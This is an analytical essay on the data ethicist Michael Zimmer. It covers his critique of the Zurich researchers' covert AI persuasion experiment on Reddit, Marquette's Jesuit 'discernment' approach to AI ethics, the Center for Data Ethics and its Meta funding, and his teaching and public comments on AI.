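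The experiment involved all three problems. Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and in one version the researchers trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, so members' own writing was used to persuade other members. In another version, a model inferred the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had posted so that the reply could be tailored to them. In every version, people argued with a machine that they had reason to think was a person.

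The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a member of the team checked each comment for harmful content. The researchers later apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, who often writes with Zimmer, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", Retraction Watch reported. Reddit responded with "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

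Gilbert, Zimmer and two colleagues wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), "There is no question: this experiment was unethical." They said the researchers had failed the people they might have manipulated.

That July, Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer (2025) discussed the case in *The Ethics of Consent*, a column for researchers who study how people use computers. They placed it alongside questions their field was already examining, including research on online platforms without explicit consent, the use of bots as "confederates" (a psychologist's term for people who secretly work for the experimenter), and how to debrief participants after a very large experiment. None of these questions depends on generative AI. If the Zurich team had hired students to pose as trauma counselors, most of the objections would still apply.

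Contextual integrity is less useful here than it was for OkCupid. It can explain why it was wrong to guess a stranger's politics from years of posts. But the main complaint is that the researchers deceived people about whom they were talking to and tried to change their minds, and older ideas about deception and consent cover that directly. Because the researchers interacted with the people they studied, even the US rules, which did not govern this Swiss study, would have counted those people as human subjects, whether or not their posts were public.

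Asking each member for consent might have ruined the experiment, because people may respond differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. But that does not justify hiding the experiment from the moderators. Buchanan and Zimmer, discussing how to recruit participants online, cite researchers who recommend working with a community's moderators and asking for their permission. If the Zurich team had asked, it might have been refused, or it might have found volunteers willing to debate on a forum where some of the participants were bots.

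Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak have also argued that breaking a platform's terms of service to collect data is not automatically unethical. That position is compatible with condemning the researchers who broke a forum's ban on AI comments. A platform's terms often protect the company that wrote them, whereas the community made this rule itself, and it protected the people the researchers were experimenting on.

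## Teaching, public talks and the idea of discernment

Zimmer's method for judging a use of data ends with the decision-maker weighing the moral considerations, which no rule can do for them. For AI, he has suggested borrowing a Jesuit way of doing this. In July 2024 he gave a keynote at the closing event of SPATIAL, a European research project on trustworthy AI that he had advised on ethics since 2021. He lists the talk's title as "Data Ethics Through Discernment? A Possible Approach to Ethics of AI". The question mark and the word "possible" suggest that he was trying the idea out.

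The SPATIAL project's closing newsletter covers the event but does not summarize the keynote. The fullest account of discernment comes from Discerning AI, a Marquette program that the Center for Data Ethics coordinates. Zimmer directs the Center, but Discerning AI has a core team, so any particular sentence on its pages may not be his.

### What discernment asks

Discernment goes back to Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century and taught a way of reflecting on a choice before making it. Marquette University's *Discerning AI Community of Practice* describes it as "an intentional process of reflection" that helps people decide wisely when a situation is complex and uncertain. Someone deciding whether to build or use an AI system would ask

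- when to use AI, and in what settings
- what human purpose it would serve
- who would benefit and who might suffer
- what values the decision reflects
- how AI could advance human dignity, justice and the common good.

Discernment starts with the question of whether a proposal is a good idea, before a compliance review would check whether it breaks a rule. *Discerning AI*, Marquette University's funding proposal for the program, presents this as a shift away from "reactive or compliance-based approaches".

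The first question leaves room to decide against using AI at all. Not all Jesuit institutions frame discernment that way. Gonzaga University's *A Call for an Integral AI* states, "Discernment will never be about whether to use technology". Marquette is not entirely consistent, since the page that asks when to use AI also discusses how AI "can – and should – shape" teaching and research, which assumes that AI will be used.

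### A worked example

Suppose a company offers a university software that predicts which first-year students will drop out. It uses their grades, their logins to course websites and their card swipes at the dining hall. (The case is invented, though Zimmer did serve on a student success analytics team at Marquette in 2022–23.)

A compliance reviewer would ask whether privacy law lets advisers see these records, whether the contract stops the company from reusing them, and whether the system is secure. If all three answers are yes, the university can go ahead.

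Discernment would take longer, because the advising office would first ask what the software is for. If the aim is to help struggling students, a warning is useless unless somebody has time to call them. If the aim is partly to protect tuition income, the office should at least admit that.

The next questions are about benefits and harms. A student who is quietly failing chemistry might get a tutor in October. The software might also wrongly flag a student because she lives at home and never eats in the dining hall, and an adviser who sees the flag might talk her out of engineering. The question about values involves the budget, because the same money could pay for another adviser. Dignity is a reason to tell students about the system and let them challenge its predictions. Another question comes from Gretchen Crowder, a campus minister at a Jesuit school, who asks in *Discernment in AI Use*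 whether people are listening to their colleagues and students when they make decisions about AI.

The office might decide to use grades and course logins but not dining hall data, tell the students, and require an adviser to speak to a student before acting on a flag. Another university could ask the same questions and decide to hire the adviser.

Using the dining hall data would also raise a privacy concern under contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, because students swipe their cards to buy lunch and do not expect an adviser to study the record. The theory would be less useful for deciding whether to hire an adviser. Discernment applies to the whole decision, including whether there is a better use for the money.

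### Does it settle anything?

Marquette accepts that two universities could reach different answers, and states on its page that discernment does not offer "predetermined answers". But a committee that already wants the software can work through all five questions and then buy it, and it would be hard to show that the committee had done the exercise badly. Discernment also has no enforcement, which was Zimmer's complaint about AI codes of conduct in 2017.

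One reply is that Marquette supplements discernment with AI guidelines and a task force that was due to make recommendations in 2026, although a community of practice, according to the Discerning AI page, does not exist to produce a single report. Discernment can also lead to definite rules that a university could adopt as policy. In *AI in Jesuit Higher Education* (2025), from the International Association of Jesuit Universities (IAJU), Pablo Garaizar Sagarminaga of the University of Deusto in Spain describes critical discernment as knowing when and how to use AI. He recommends that students build core cognitive skills without AI in their early university years and later use it in the ways their future professions do.

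Discernment appears to be a good way to write and revise rules but a poor replacement for them, so the proposal's emphasis on moving away from compliance seems overdone. A student whose university has sold their records needs a rule against such sales, however carefully the university reflected beforehand.

The other objection is that discernment comes from one religious tradition, while AI affects people of every religion and none. Shion Guha, who taught a class on ethics and technology at Marquette, drew on other religious frameworks and on secular ones. The National Catholic Reporter quoted him as saying "we would actually be biasing ourselves" by using only one type.

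An atheist could answer all five of Marquette's questions. God and prayer do not appear on the Discerning AI page, and Zimmer asks much the same things without any religious language. In Marquette University's *Centering ethics in a data-driven world*, he says that data ethics involves asking who benefits from a system, who is harmed, and whose voices and data it includes. But if the questions work equally well without the Jesuit tradition, it is less clear what the tradition adds beyond a vocabulary that people at a Jesuit university already share. That shared vocabulary may be quite useful on a campus where nurses, engineers and theologians all have to discuss the same software.

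### The Center for Data Ethics

Marquette announced the Center in February 2022 as the Center for Data, Ethics, and Society. "There is a deliberate comma between 'data' and 'ethics,'" Zimmer said in the announcement, which WisPolitics' *Marquette University* (2022) reprinted. He explained that the Center would look broadly at how data affects society. The Center's website now omits that comma, although its Bluesky account still used the old name in October 2025.

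The Center's stated aims have also changed. The 2022 announcement listed biased algorithms, the unequal effects of automated decisions, surveillance and corporate responsibility, but did not mention AI by name. A later Marquette page, still using the Center's old name, added the growth of AI. The current page, Marquette University's *Center for Data Ethics*, puts "data and AI" in the opening line and names ethical discernment as part of the Center's approach.

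According to Marquette University's *Campus Conversations on Data, Ethics, and Society*, the business ethicist Andrew Gustafson of Creighton University gave the keynote at the launch on April 4, 2022, on data ethics from the perspective of Ignatian (Jesuit) values.

The Center also pays for some student research and travel. Alec Romero, for example, presented work in Chicago on how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses electronic monitoring and personal data.

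Some of the Center's invited speakers have been sharp critics of the technology industry. Alex Hanna spoke at a Milwaukee bookshop on October 6, 2025 about *The AI Con*, a book she co-wrote on resisting the industry's hype. The Center scheduled a lunch talk by Ben Green for December 3, 2026 on *Algorithmic Realism*, his book about data science practices that promote social justice. A November 2024 symposium featured Alondra Nelson, who had directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. Zimmer does not necessarily agree with the speakers.

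Zimmer says the Center contributes to campus-wide guidance on AI, but it is unclear how much of that guidance it wrote. The guidance in Marquette University's *Jesuit Values and AI* has a similar tone, saying that "how and why we use AI matters." The AI Task Force, a separate body, surveyed faculty and staff in spring 2026 and planned to publish its recommendations that summer, according to Marquette University's *Marquette’s human-centered approach to AI echoes Pope Leo’s encyclical* (2026).

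The Center held three listening sessions of its own that summer, with 25 faculty and staff. Participants talked about ethical judgment and the formation of students, and wanted better coordination across campus. The group was small, and people who attend a session on discernment probably already favor the idea.

The idea of discernment has since spread well beyond the Center. Marquette University's *What Are We Building?* announces a "year-long communal discernment exercise" about AI for 2026–27, inspired by Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Center is co-sponsoring one of the talks, and Discerning AI is part of the program. Zimmer gave his Delft keynote almost two years before the encyclical appeared.

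### Money from Facebook and Meta

Zimmer received two unrestricted gifts totaling $175,000, one from Facebook in 2019 and one from Meta in 2022. Unrestricted gifts are generally not tied to a particular project. Zimmer's curriculum vitae lists the second gift under both "Applied Research Ethics" and the Center's name, so Meta seems to have helped fund the Center in its first year. The two gifts make up about two-fifths of the outside funding since 2019 that the curriculum vitae credits to him personally.

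Zimmer's relationship with Meta went beyond money. In 2022 he organized an invitation-only workshop in Dublin with Meta and the Institute of International and European Affairs on how internet researchers can collect data under data protection law. According to the Center's account in Marquette University's *Center for Data Ethics*, the discussion took place in Meta's office with regulators present. Meta had an obvious interest in the subject because it controls much of the data that researchers want.

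There is also evidence of independence. From 2021 to 2023, Zimmer sat on a committee of academics that advised the news site Gizmodo on its release of the Facebook Papers, internal documents a whistleblower had taken from the company. He built the Zuckerberg Files, an archive of public statements by Facebook's founder, and was still giving interviews about it in 2024. In 2025 he co-signed a guide that defends some scraping even when a platform forbids it. The Center belongs to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research.

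The gifts do not appear to have stopped him from criticizing the company or working on projects it would dislike. A subtler effect, such as an influence on which questions he chose to study, would be very hard to detect.

### Courses and teaching tools

Zimmer teaches courses at Marquette ranging from general undergraduate classes to graduate seminars. According to the university's *Computer Science (COSC)* course catalog, Data, Ethics and Society requires no background in computing and counts toward the core curriculum. It covers privacy, social media, automation, content moderation, ethical hacking, and AI and algorithmic bias. An older Marquette bulletin lists the course as Computers, Ethics and Society.

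Professional Ethics in Computer & Data Science is for students who have taken data structures, and uses case studies and current events to teach about computer crime, intellectual property, AI and professional codes. AI is one subject among several in both undergraduate courses. Zimmer's graduate courses include Data Ethics and a seminar on Critical Algorithm Studies, which studies algorithms as social and political things as well as technical ones.

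He also studies how other people teach ethics. With the Center's support, his student Marely Rivera helped analyze 788 data science programs and more than 9,000 course offerings. She compared them with the skills recommended for data science students by the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. In 2023 Zimmer and Jessica Vitak won $4,625 from the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab for a "benchmarking study" of ethics education and preparedness among AI researchers. His curriculum vitae lists no publication with a matching title.

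In 2024 the National Science Foundation awarded a larger grant, $400,000 over three years, to Zimmer, Vitak and Casey Fiesler to develop teaching materials on the ethical use of pervasive data. In 2026 the three presented the PERVADE Data Ethics Tool at a conference on computer science education. Its subtitle, "Supporting Reflexive Research Ethics Education", suggests that the tool gets researchers to examine their own choices, which would be similar to discernment.

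The proposal for Discerning AI mentions teaching modules, an undergraduate minor, a professional certificate and an interactive website modeled on MIT's Moral Machine, which asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The Moral Machine is an odd model because it made people choose between two fixed outcomes, whereas discernment is supposed to include asking whether the car should be on the road. The designers would need to let users reject the choices they are given.

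Zimmer has also spoken about discernment to other teachers in Jesuit education. The schedule in Fordham University's *Ignation AI* lists him on a Marquette panel about using discernment to bring AI into the curriculum.

### What he has said about AI in public

Zimmer's broadest public claim is that technology is a "Faustian bargain" in which every advantage comes with a matching disadvantage. He was more specific in a September 2023 Marquette University interview, *The good, the bad and the promising aspects of artificial intelligence*, which covers most of his known views on AI.

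Zimmer said that training AI systems on people's social media information raises "real privacy concerns". This is his clearest public statement that his earlier argument applies to training data, though he did not say when such training would be acceptable.

**Jobs.** Some jobs were "very much in jeopardy" because a chatbot could produce basic texts. He gave no numbers or timescale.

Zimmer thought AI systems raise serious questions of bias and fairness when nobody can easily assess how they reach decisions or how they might affect vulnerable people.

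Zimmer said that no existing law dealt directly with AI's effects on society and the economy, or with the ethical questions it raises. That was slightly too strong even then, because China's rules on generative AI had taken effect the month before. It is now out of date, because the European Union has passed its AI Act, which he mentioned as a draft.

Zimmer said there was "a lot of noise" about AI taking over the world and humans facing extinction, and called this "far from a real concern, despite what science fiction movies might say". He contrasted these scenarios with the harms people were already experiencing.

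He did not argue for this at length. The closest he came to giving a reason was earlier in the interview, when he said that tools like ChatGPT are "narrow" AI, working only within a limited range of functions, and that general AI is still far away. That premise is much weaker now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. This removes much of the support for ruling out an AI catastrophe, though it does not show that one will happen. The present harms he listed are real, but they are not evidence against future ones. He may have changed his mind since 2023, but no later statement from him on the subject has turned up.

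His more recent interviews are mostly about other topics. Zimmer lists television reports on deepfake nudes from May 2024 and June 2025 in *Press & Media*, along with a November 2025 article in *The Register* on workplace monitoring software. Four of the ten items for 2026 are about data centers, which technology companies have been planning and building in Wisconsin. He also joined a panel on them at Marquette's law school that year. The list gives headlines and dates, so it shows what reporters asked him about but not whether he supports the data centers.
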